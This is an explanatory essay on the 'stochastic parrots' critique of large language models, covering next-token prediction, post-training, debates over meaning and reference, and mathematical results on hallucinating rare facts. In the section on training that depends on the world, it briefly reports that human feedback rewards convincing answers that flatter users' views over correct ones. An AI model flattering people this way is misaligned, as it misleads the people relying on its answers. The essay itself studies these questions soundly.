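# The "stochastic parrots" critique of large language models and what it means for high-stakes professional work

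## How language models work and what "stochastic parrot" first meant

"Stochastic parrot" is a metaphor for a large language model, the kind of computer system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, and to parrot is to repeat words without understanding them. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, coined the phrase with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a conference paper about the risks of building ever larger models.

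The phrase soon spread beyond the conference. In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, reads the tweet as an attempt to defuse the description by applying it to everybody. The American Dialect Society made the phrase its AI-related word of the year for 2023. It now stands for a wider case than the paper made: that language models cannot reason about causes, that they invent things where their training text is thin, and that nobody should trust them with consequential work. The systems have also changed, so a fair test of this case has to start with what a language model does and which parts of today's systems existed when the paper was written.

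### From the next token to the agent

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Suppose the text so far reads "In England, the time limit for suing over a breach of contract is". A model might return these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
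| six | 0.80 |
| twelve | 0.12 |
| three | 0.05 |
| all others together | 0.03 |

Six years is right for an ordinary contract, twelve for a contract made as a deed, and three for a personal injury claim. A separate piece of software picks a token from the list, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. If the software always takes the most probable token, it always picks "six". If it draws in proportion to the probabilities, it picks "twelve" about one time in eight. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step, so if "years" has a probability of 0.95 after "six", then "six years" has a probability of 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

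The model does not look up the statute at any step in this procedure, but its probabilities reflect patterns in legal texts. Those texts mostly give six years, and if the prompt mentions a deed, a good model shifts most of the probability to "twelve".

The model's probabilities come from pretraining. The training software shows the model a passage from a very large body of text and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. If that token is "six", the penalty is 0.22 for a model that gave it a probability of 0.80 and 2.12 for a model that gave it 0.12. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the penalty slightly, and moves on to the next token. The penalty measures how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true, so the software adjusts the parameters in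 the same way for a web page that misstates the time limit as for one that gets it right.

All of this existed in 2020, and some of it dated back decades. Claude Shannon proposed language models in 1949, and engineers began using them in speech recognition in the early 1980s. Those early models used perhaps five words of context. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can use far more, and its performance kept improving as developers added parameters and training text. Google's 2019 model BERT had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes.

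When the "stochastic parrots" paper was written, a language model was usually one part of a larger system, Bender recalled in an October 2024 interview published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025). For example, a transcription program produced several possible word sequences for a recording, and the language model ranked them by how closely they resembled its training text. The information came from the person speaking. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had begun to generate text, but this use was still so rare that Bender and her co-authors on the paper felt they were "on thin ice" in warning about it.

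Developers have since added training methods that bear directly on whether the metaphor still fits. Post-training starts from a pretrained model and changes which outputs it is likely to produce. In one common form, people compare pairs of outputs, and the training software raises the probability of outputs like the ones they preferred. In another, a program checks the result, by running a piece of code or comparing a sum with the known answer, and training raises the probability of the tokens that led to a success. A high probability then means something closer to "likely to earn the reward" than simply "common in the training text", and the reward may depend on truth, the raters' taste, or a mixture of the two. In late 2020 researchers routinely fine-tuned pretrained models for single tasks using labelled examples, and a few groups had experimented with human preferences. ChatGPT, which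 made this kind of training familiar to the public, came out in November 2022.

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. The steps help because each token the model produces becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. For example, once the model has written "the parties signed this as a deed", its probabilities for the time limit change.

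Retrieval and tools change the model's input. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant documents, such as the Limitation Act 1980, and pastes passages into the prompt, so that the answer can draw on the statute as well as on the model's parameters. Researchers had prototypes of this in 2020. In an agent, the model also writes commands, a program carries them out, and the results are added to the text for the next round. A legal agent might search for the contract, open it, check whether it is a deed and run a date calculation before it drafts any advice. Neither retrieval nor agents were in ordinary use when "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was written. The paper was about pretrained models, at most fine-tuned for a task, that produced text in a single pass from their own parameters.

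### The 2021 paper

The argument about language starts from an old idea in linguistics, that a language is a system of signs, each pairing a form, such as a string of letters, with a meaning. Because training text consists only of forms, Bender and colleagues concluded that a model trained on it has no access to meaning, however well it scores on tests of understanding. They relied for this theory on an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, known for its thought experiment about an octopus. They also cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from test questions and found that the models' high scores had depended on those cues. These experiments are good evidence of how particular systems of the BERT generation passed particular tests, but they cannot show that every system trained on text must pass in the same way. The general conclusion therefore depends on the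 theory.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model's text seems meaningful because the reader supplies the meaning, so its coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". People who talk to each other share common ground and know that they share it. They intend to convey something, and they keep track of what the other person believes. Readers do the same with text by someone they have never met. They build a partial picture of the author and of what the author takes for granted, and they use it to interpret the words. They do this out of habit with machine-generated text too, even though it has no author.

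"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model on pages 616 and 617 as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, using probabilistic information about how those forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". Bender has since said that the verb "to parrot" was a better source for the image than the bird, since real parrots surely have inner lives of some kind. A common objection is that these systems produce sentences nobody has written before. The word "stochastic" already allows for this, since it describes repetition that is random and seldom verbatim.

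A footnote on the same page matters a good deal for professional work. By 2021 developers could already steer a model's output towards a chosen style or topic, and one might mistake such steering for a kind of intention. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" proposes to distinguish the two by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the output. This test concerns people and institutions, so they cannot pass it by improving the model.

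The most vivid example of harm in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is a machine translation error. In 2017 a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The automatic translation rendered it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him. The man meant something by his post and the software lost that meaning, but a reader without Arabic couldn't have noticed because the wrong translation was fluent Hebrew. The paper suggests that large models, which produce longer fluent passages, could hide the clues that reveal such errors. In 2021 this was a prediction, based on one short phrase mistranslated by a different kind of system.

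The same story shows why Bender and colleagues recommend, in another footnote, that evaluators look at the worst case too. Developers usually report average test scores and hand-picked best cases. An average over a million translated posts barely changes when one greeting is turned into a threat, even if that error leads to a man's arrest. To find such failures, the paper suggests a pre-mortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes.

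Much of the paper is about other problems with language models. It cites an estimate that training emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide in one extreme case, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person, and points out that the people likely to suffer most from climate change gain least from the models. It also argues that vast, undocumented collections of web text over-represent dominant groups and pass on their prejudices. Google, where Gebru and Mitchell worked, dismissed both within months, reportedly because it was alarmed by the paper, though the company described Gebru's departure as a resignation.

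### Three claims under one name

People who call a model a stochastic parrot may be making any of three claims, and the kind of evidence differs for each.

1. The meaning claim: training on text gives a model no access to what words mean.
2. The recombination claim: the output recombines observed text with no model of the world behind it, and so the system fails on questions about causes and on rare cases, those of which the training data hold few examples or none.
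3. The accountability claim: fluent text misleads readers, and nobody answers for its truth.

The paper explicitly makes both the meaning claim and the accountability claim. It returns to accountability several times, and its conclusion lists wrongful arrest among the harms that may result when people mistake a model's output for the words of someone who is accountable for them.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes only part of the recombination claim. It describes a model as "stitching together" language and states that the resulting text is not grounded in "any model of the world". But it draws no conclusion from this about cause and effect, and it never discusses whether models invent facts that their training data seldom mention. Its closest point about thin data is a warning that poorly documented social movements will leave no trace in a model, which concerns missing views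 rather than invented facts. One passage suggests that models can reproduce rare facts. It notes that large models follow their training data so closely that an attacker can extract personal details about individuals, and a private person's details are rarely mentioned in that data. The paper also reprints a biography that GPT-3 produced of the commander of the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company, with ranks, dates and postings. It uses the biography to illustrate how coherent the text seems, and does not check whether the details are true.

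The rest of the claim came later, some of it from Bender. She said in a TIME profile that expecting a machine-learning system to learn something that is not in its training data is expecting magic. WHYY's radio segment *Artificial voices sound like us* reports her view that these systems do not reason. Causal inference researchers predicted that the systems would fail on causal questions, and some of them borrowed the parrot metaphor to make the point.

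Bender made her strongest claim at Harvey Mudd College, where she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that one might as well ask a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*. The remark can mean that next-token prediction does not aim at truth. That is fair for a model that has only been pretrained, because pretraining rewards only agreement with the text. It is less fair once developers have rewarded correct answers in post-training. The remark can also be read as a claim about how often the output is right. On that reading, the comparison fails even for the contract example above, because the model's probabilities change in the right direction when the contract becomes a deed, while the toy's answers have no connection with the question.

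One of the three claims can also be true when another is false. A system might have no access to meaning in the linguist's sense and still give the right time limit nearly every time, or it might understand contracts as well as any solicitor and still give advice that no one is answerable for. Test results are mostly evidence about the recombination claim. They are a poor guide to the meaning claim, as "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" insisted in 2021, and they have little bearing on who answers for an error.

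### A description or an argument?

Bender and Mitchell both returned to the phrase in 2026. In a May post, Bender calls it a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis, and criticizes people who leave weighty decisions to text that nobody is accountable for. She had already told Costello and colleagues in their interview that the phrase is "just a description" when applied to a language model and an insult only when applied to a person. In a recent opinion piece for Tech Policy Press, *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Nanna Inie object to chatbots designed to create the illusion of a conversation partner when no one is accountable for the text. Their follow-up, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), advises writers to assign agency to the people who use a system and never to the system.

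Critics have still treated the phrase as an argument. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges holds that the 2021 paper should have been at least two papers, one of them full of valid ethical concerns, and that the core claim of the other is either irrelevant or wrong in every detail. Bender's clarification does not fully answer this criticism, because a description can be false. The claim that a system has no model of the world is about how the system works, and researchers can check it by examining the system's internals. Bender herself also makes a claim that evidence could support or undermine. In the encyclopedia article, she offers an "alternative hypothesis" to the claim that language models reason, which is that the system repeatedly outputs likely next words and the people who test it interpret the result as reasoning.

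In March 2026, Mitchell clarified that she applies the phrase to language models, not to whole AI systems. A law firm or hospital, however, generally buys a whole system, with search, databases and checking software around the model. The narrower scope makes the metaphor easier to defend but less informative about what such a buyer should expect.

Even defenders of the parrot image are unsure how far it extends. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer, had proposed the term "stochastic flocks" for copies of a model that regulate one another. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, he says Mitchell's post helped raise his doubts about that extension. He also maintains that serious criticism of language models never depended on their being useless. Salvaggio (2026) reads the 2021 definition line by line and has the most trouble with its statement that a model's text is not grounded in any model of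 the reader's state of mind, since an industry now uses human feedback to adjust models to please an imagined reader. He concedes less on meaning. A model connected to live railway data can usefully tell a traveller whether the train has left, but the train's position reaches the model as more text, and he thinks this changes little about meaning.

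## Whether text alone can teach a system what words mean

The claim that text gives a model no access to meaning is older than the parrot metaphor. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that no system can learn what words mean from text alone, whatever its design and however much text it gets. ("NLU" is short for natural language understanding.) Their argument has three premises:

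1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only forms.
3. Data that show only one side of a relation do not give a learner enough to work out the other side.

If all three are true, a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller state the first premise in set notation. E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an utterance means recovering i from e. If someone says "Open the window!", e is the string of words and i is a request to open a particular window. Intents can also concern abstract things, such as bank accounts, or situations the speaker has only imagined.

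The second premise is true by definition, because Bender and Koller use "language model" only for systems trained purely to predict strings. That definition excludes most of the chatbots people use today, which have also gone through post-training. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and they tell a story about an octopus to make it plausible.

### The octopus and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat over an underwater telegraph cable. A brilliant octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

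O handles small talk well because such messages mostly serve a social purpose and only need to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult and sends B instructions for building one. O has never come across a coconut or a rope, so it sends something B often wrote in reply to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them, and O can't give a useful reply.

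Bender and Koller predict that O could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. They also predict that O's messages will eventually give it away, because people keep finding new things to say and O has only old exchanges to go on. They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2 and printed the first five continuations, one of which advised punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They judged the sum to be beyond "any pure LM".

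The prediction about messages now looks wrong. Two years later, language models could solve complex quantitative problems. Gyges points to an early version of GPT-4, reportedly trained only on text, that worked out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested arranging the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and laying the laptop on top.

The bear example is also a poor test of the premise it illustrates. A needs a useful paragraph about sticks, and an octopus that had overheard enough talk about weapons could write one without being able to recognise a stick. Bender and Koller admit that the emergency also calls for reasoning and creative thinking, and they add two narrower tests. In one, a model trained on many Java programs, but on no data about what programs do, must run one. In the other, a model trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled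 photographs must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Their point is that these tests are "ridiculous", since nothing in the training connects the words with the dogs. They are right that such a model would fail, but a law firm can learn little from this, because a system that could never find a coconut on a beach might still write accurately about the law on importing coconuts.

They also cite studies of how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and infants from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when they heard a live speaker, but not from television or radio. Television pairs words with pictures, though, so these findings suggest that children need another person, which is different from needing something outside language. The findings are weak evidence about a machine that reads hundreds of billions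 of words.

Gyges calls the argument circular because it defines meaning as something outside language and then observes that text is language. That objection is a little too quick. The first two premises establish only that the meanings are missing from the data. The conclusion that no learner could work them out also depends on the third premise, that a learner cannot infer what its data leaves out. This is a claim about learning, and it could be false, since scientists often infer things they have not observed from things they have.

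### Meaning as a word's role among other words

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise, at least as the octopus story presents it. Their best example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of paper, but if a country issued stamps made of glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages, people would still recognise them as stamps. Nobody has considered all these objects in advance, so the objects cannot fix the concept. Piantadosi and Hill think the concept's role among other concepts fixes it. You pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. When credit cards were introduced, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Philosophers call this conceptual role theory. If it is right, a model that has learned how stamps, letters and payment are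 related has learned a good part of what "stamp" means.

Piantadosi and Hill also reject the third premise. They argue that because human concepts produced the text, a learner may be able to work back from the text to the concepts, much as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They also cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data contained no zinc ions, yet it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the spot where a zinc ion belongs. They consider it an empirical question whether text reveals enough about human concepts, and they think the evidence so far supports a partial yes.

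Some of that evidence comes from experiments by Patel and Pavlick, which Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. The experimenters gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue, and then asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well, though this result alone could be recall, since many web pages list such codes. But GPT-3 also coped with a similar test that used directions such as "left" and "north" on a small grid of text characters, even when the experimenters rotated the grid. This suggests that GPT-3 had learned from text how the words relate to each other, and that a few examples were enough to connect them to something new.

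The postage stamp example weakens Bender and Koller's octopus argument more than it weakens their definition of meaning. They define meaning by what speakers intend, and a speaker can intend to say something about stamps in general, or about justice, without an object to point at. Piantadosi and Hill also concede that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like.

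### Words that inherit their reference

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) opens with a thought experiment. Ants at a picnic happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, just as your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false, because it was Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

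Suppose that Luke had never heard of Peano until he read that one sentence in a very short article. Everything he believes about Peano is false, but happens to be true of Gödel. His text is still about Peano, because he took the name from people who had taken it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Experts can also connect a word to what it refers to. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches with the word "beech", because ordinary speakers defer to people who know trees. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this view, called externalism, in the 1970s.

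Externalism challenges the idea that a word's meaning is only its role. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same conclusions from the word "water", but people on Earth were talking about H₂O and people on Twin Earth were talking about XYZ.

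It is also a problem for Bender and Koller. A model's training text comes from people whose words already refer to things, so the model's word "Peano" may refer to Peano even though the model has encountered only text. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved this, and they think it depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers, as Luke does, unlike the ants.

*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that nearly any sentence has several possible interpretations, that only the speaker's intentions can settle which is correct, and that language models have no intentions of the right sort. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention required can be minimal. A small child who says "dog" implicitly intends to use the word as other people do, but could not explain this. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even so slight an intention. To make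 readers less sure of their intuitions, they imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, which he has learned to use well. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to the mathematician Peano. The example shows that having only text does not rule out reference, but it cannot show that a model has joined the community of speakers, because Izzy is a person and readers will assume he has intentions.

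Mandelkern and Linzen's reply does not contradict any of the three premises. Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn how words relate to the world, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the model's words do relate to it, which could be true even if the model had learned nothing about the relation. Their standard is also easy to meet, as Luke's mistake shows. If a model makes up a court case, the case's name has no chain of speakers behind it, so on this account it refers to nothing.

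### Training that depends on the world

In the peer-reviewed version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière require more than an inherited history for a system's internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models easily meet the condition about information. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only through other people's words, but their thoughts are still about uranium. A model is just one step further removed. The condition about selection is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards only a match with the text. They therefore rely mostly on post-training with human feedback, in which people rank answers partly by whether they are true. If raters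 prefer "six years" in the contract example because it is the right time limit, training favours whatever inside the model tracks the law. More tentatively, they suggest that pretraining may be enough in closed domains such as board games, where tracking the board is the best way to predict the next move.

A rater who wrongly believes that the limit is three years will reward the answer "three". Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) add in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that users often prefer a convincing answer that flatters their view to a correct one. Human feedback therefore selects partly for what people believe or like to hear. Feedback is tied more closely to the world when a program checks the answers.

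Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that a direct connection to things in the world is the only kind of grounding that matters here, but argues that nobody has yet shown how models get it. When Coelho Mollo and Millière restated their case in a blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a commenter objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they claim only that a model's states are about things. They say explicitly that this does not amount to understanding language or having a mind.

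This reply denies the second premise only for models trained beyond pretraining, and Bender and Koller could agree with much of it. They exempted systems trained on further data, such as reading tests with marked answers, from their argument. They also accepted that Java code containing unit tests (short checks that state what a program should return for a given input) would give a learner "partial grounding". Developers now train models against running code, theorem provers and exam questions, so Gyges argues that these models have some access to meaning by the 2020 paper's standard. That reading of the paper is hard to fault.

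Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other data, such as photographs, to the extent that those data reveal what speakers intend. Bender grants models trained on both images and text a "thin" understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière are stricter about images. They imagine a brain implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Such a model would have far richer data than any chatbot, but it would still only be predicting records of other people's contact with the world. In their view, pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning, which depends on whether training has favoured keeping track of the world.

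Tools change the situation more than pictures do. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a columnist for The Argument describes asking GPT-2, a model with pretraining only, "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with an invented story about a president who resigned under fire. The same columnist was using Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to modify a video game, and told it that the game had crashed. Claude found a screenshot of the error message on the computer, read it and changed the code, after which the game worked. To do this, it had to connect the word "crashed" with a fault in a particular program, which is close to what Bender and Koller's Java test requires. Salvaggio's point about live railway data is that the train's position reaches the model as more text. That point has less force here, because Claude's changes affected what the game did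 next.

### Which claims a test could settle

Some of the claims that people make when they call a model a parrot are open to testing and others are not.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model only tallies which words follow which | Sensible answers to passages that occur nowhere in its training text |
| Its skill is a surface pattern that breaks on unfamiliar problems | Good results on problems built to differ from the training text |
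| It cannot revise what it has learned, because its parameters no longer change | Answers that change correctly when the prompt supplies new facts, unless one insists that only a change of parameters counts |
| It has no goals | Steady pursuit of an aim across many steps, unless one insists that the aim must be "its own" |
| It cannot reason, because reasoning means answering to others for what one says | Nothing the model does, since this depends on the standing people give it |
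| It does not really understand, however well it performs | Nothing |

The claim about tallying accurately described the language models of the 1980s but is false of transformers. The claim about unfamiliar problems is an open empirical question, and the answer differs for each kind of problem. No measurement can settle the claims at the bottom of the table, although the point about answering to others still matters a great deal to anyone who wants someone to be legally responsible for the work.

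Bender and Koller came close to turning a testable claim into an untestable one when they discussed machine translation. Researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller acknowledged that if such systems ever matched ordinary ones, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. If one said the same of every task a model learns to do, no success could count against their theory.

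### Whether writing out the steps is reasoning

Reasoning models have started a similar dispute about the word "reasoning". Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, accept that the parrot metaphor suited earlier models. They argue that reasoning models work through a problem as a person does, writing down a step, building on it, and sometimes noticing a mistake and going back. If reasoning is the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, then behaving this way is enough. People also use shortcuts they have picked up from others without grasping the principle. Kempt and Lavie still expect this kind of reasoning to be brittle, because a model without common sense can carry one wrong step through to its answer.

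Kempt and Lavie cite a mathematical result that transformers which write out intermediate steps can solve a strictly larger class of problems than transformers which answer at once. They also cite an experiment in which a model achieved the same result when meaningless filler tokens replaced the written steps. At least in some cases, then, the model needs the extra computation that more tokens allow, and the written steps may not describe how it reached the answer.

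Floridi and colleagues, who limit their case to text-only models, deny that these models reason. A model asked why a car will not start on a cold morning may suggest a weak battery or thickened oil, then settle on the battery. This resembles inference to the best explanation, which means listing possible causes and picking the one that best fits the evidence. Floridi and colleagues argue that the model has only absorbed how people write such explanations. They say it produces hypotheses without testing them, and that a prompt such as "let's think step by step" only makes it imitate the look of a worked solution.

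The two sides agree that the models do not understand, and they expect them to fail in odd ways. One side defines reasoning by what a system does, while the other also requires the system to check its explanations against the world. Experiments can't settle which definition is right. They could, however, test one claim by Floridi and colleagues, who suspect that a model that beats people on a reasoning test has met similar problems in training and would fail on a problem with an unfamiliar twist. Floridi and colleagues also argue that if a model needs outside tools to verify its answers, this only proves their point. That may be true of the model alone, but a law firm uses the model together with its tools. When an agent looks up the contract, runs the date calculation and corrects its draft, the whole system has done some checking.

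### Understanding and reliability

For someone deciding whether to rely on a system, whether it understands is a separate question from how often it is right. People rightly trust a pocket calculator's sums even though it understands nothing about numbers. Luke understands English, and his text is about Peano, but anyone who copies it into an exam will credit the theorem to the wrong man.

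## Why language models invent rare facts: the mathematical results

Language models rarely get a country's capital wrong, but they do badly on the birthdays of people who are not famous. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a hallucination.

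On the parrot view, a language model invents facts because it strings likely words together without knowing which claims are true. Kalai and several co-authors have a more exact explanation that predicts what kinds of facts a model will get wrong and roughly how often. It applies to any system that learns by matching the statistics of text, even one that understood every word.

### Facts that appear only once

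*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) assumes conditions much more favorable to the model than those in the real world. Every training document is true and states at most one fact, the facts never change, and no prompt is misleading. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule lets a reader work out one from the others. One example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. An inequality such as 572 < 120,523 is not arbitrary, because anyone who has learned the rule can check it without having seen it before.

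A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is making a good prediction. If the same software wrote whole sentences about who ate what and where, nearly all of them would be false. Pretraining also rewards a model for predicting the next word well, and Kalai and Vempala ask how many falsehoods such a model must produce when people use it to write.

The answer depends on how much the training data leave out, which can be estimated with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a collection of documents mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people who appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next mention will concern somebody new is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. This works because a mention removed at random has a 20% chance of being one of those 200, in which case the other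 999 don't include that person. The next mention to arrive has almost the same chance of concerning somebody new.

If a model is calibrated, this estimate also predicts how often it will invent birthdays. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. Roughly speaking, Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability appear in real text equally often on average. Such a model has to give about 20% of its probability to birthdays that weren't in its training data, because they make up about 20% of what people write next. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one, so almost all of the 20% goes to false statements.

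Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the last term is negligible for any modern training set. The term before it depends on the subject. For what a stranger ate for lunch, it is also negligible, because there are so many possible wrong answers. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 0.82. Subtracting that from 20% gives a number well below zero, so this version of the bound guarantees nothing about birthdays. A later version fixes this. Kalai and Vempala also describe a crude program that is nearly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate no higher than the share of facts seen once, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum that holds in general.

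The theorem gives no reason to expect models to invent the kinds of facts that usually appear many times in their training data. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so even an article nobody cites tends to appear on a CV, a university page and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for models to invent references, although invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations at the time. They suggest that the models may have lacked the capacity to store so many titles. Leading court cases also appear many times, because later judgments and textbooks cite them, while an unreported ruling may appear only once. The theorem therefore probably does not explain the best-known legal failures, such as the invented cases that cost some American lawyers a $5,000 fine in 2023.

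Collecting more text may not stop models from inventing rare facts, because a larger collection also brings in more facts that appear only once. In many kinds of data, the share of items that occur exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows.

### From writing statements to judging them

The 2024 theorem left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know", both of which matter in practice. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add both in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, and reach the result by a different method. They compare writing a valid statement with telling valid statements from errors, which is in a sense easier.

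Imagine a test, which they call "is it valid?", made up of many statements. Half come from the same source as the training data, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test without further training. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability greater than 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem connects the model's mistakes on the test with its mistakes as a writer:

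err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the "is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong.
- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. The bars stand for the number of members, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. The model gives them some total probability, the source of the training data gives them another, and δ is the difference between the two totals.

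The proof separates two mistakes a model can make on the test, accepting an error and rejecting a valid text. The model generates each error it accepts with probability above 1/|E|, but that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

For rejected texts, the argument depends on the model being calibrated. Suppose the model rejects valid texts that together make up 20% of the source. Since valid texts are half of the test, it gets 10% of the test wrong. A calibrated model also gives about 20% of its own probability to texts below the threshold. At most |V| of those texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the 20% goes to errors, so the model's error rate when generating text is again about twice the share of the test it gets wrong.

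Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too little or too much probability, scaling all their probabilities slightly up or down by the same factor would lower the training penalty, so training would normally have made that change already.

In the birthday example, suppose 20% of the mentions concern people who appear only once. About 20% of future questions will then be about people the model has never read about. It has no basis for choosing one date over another for these people, so its best strategy on the test is to reject every date, which gets about 10% of the test wrong. Doubling that gives 20%, and subtracting |V|/|E| lowers it by only 2/364, or about half a percentage point, because each question has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues sum this up by saying that a pretrained model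 should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

That figure is a rule of thumb. Their exact theorem for arbitrary facts also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, this lowers the guaranteed minimum by half a percentage point to about 19% with a billion examples, and to below 8% with a million.

### Where the bounds do not apply

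The bounds apply to facts that follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, gives the example of pet photographs, from which software can learn to tell cats from dogs but can never learn to identify a pet's birthday. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, as the visible differences between cats and dogs do, and large models make few mistakes with them.

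Models also make mistakes on questions that follow simple rules, but for other reasons. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten separate trials. The word reaches the model as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which represent letters poorly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out in its written steps and correctly counted one. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact that follows no rule, such as a stranger's birthday.

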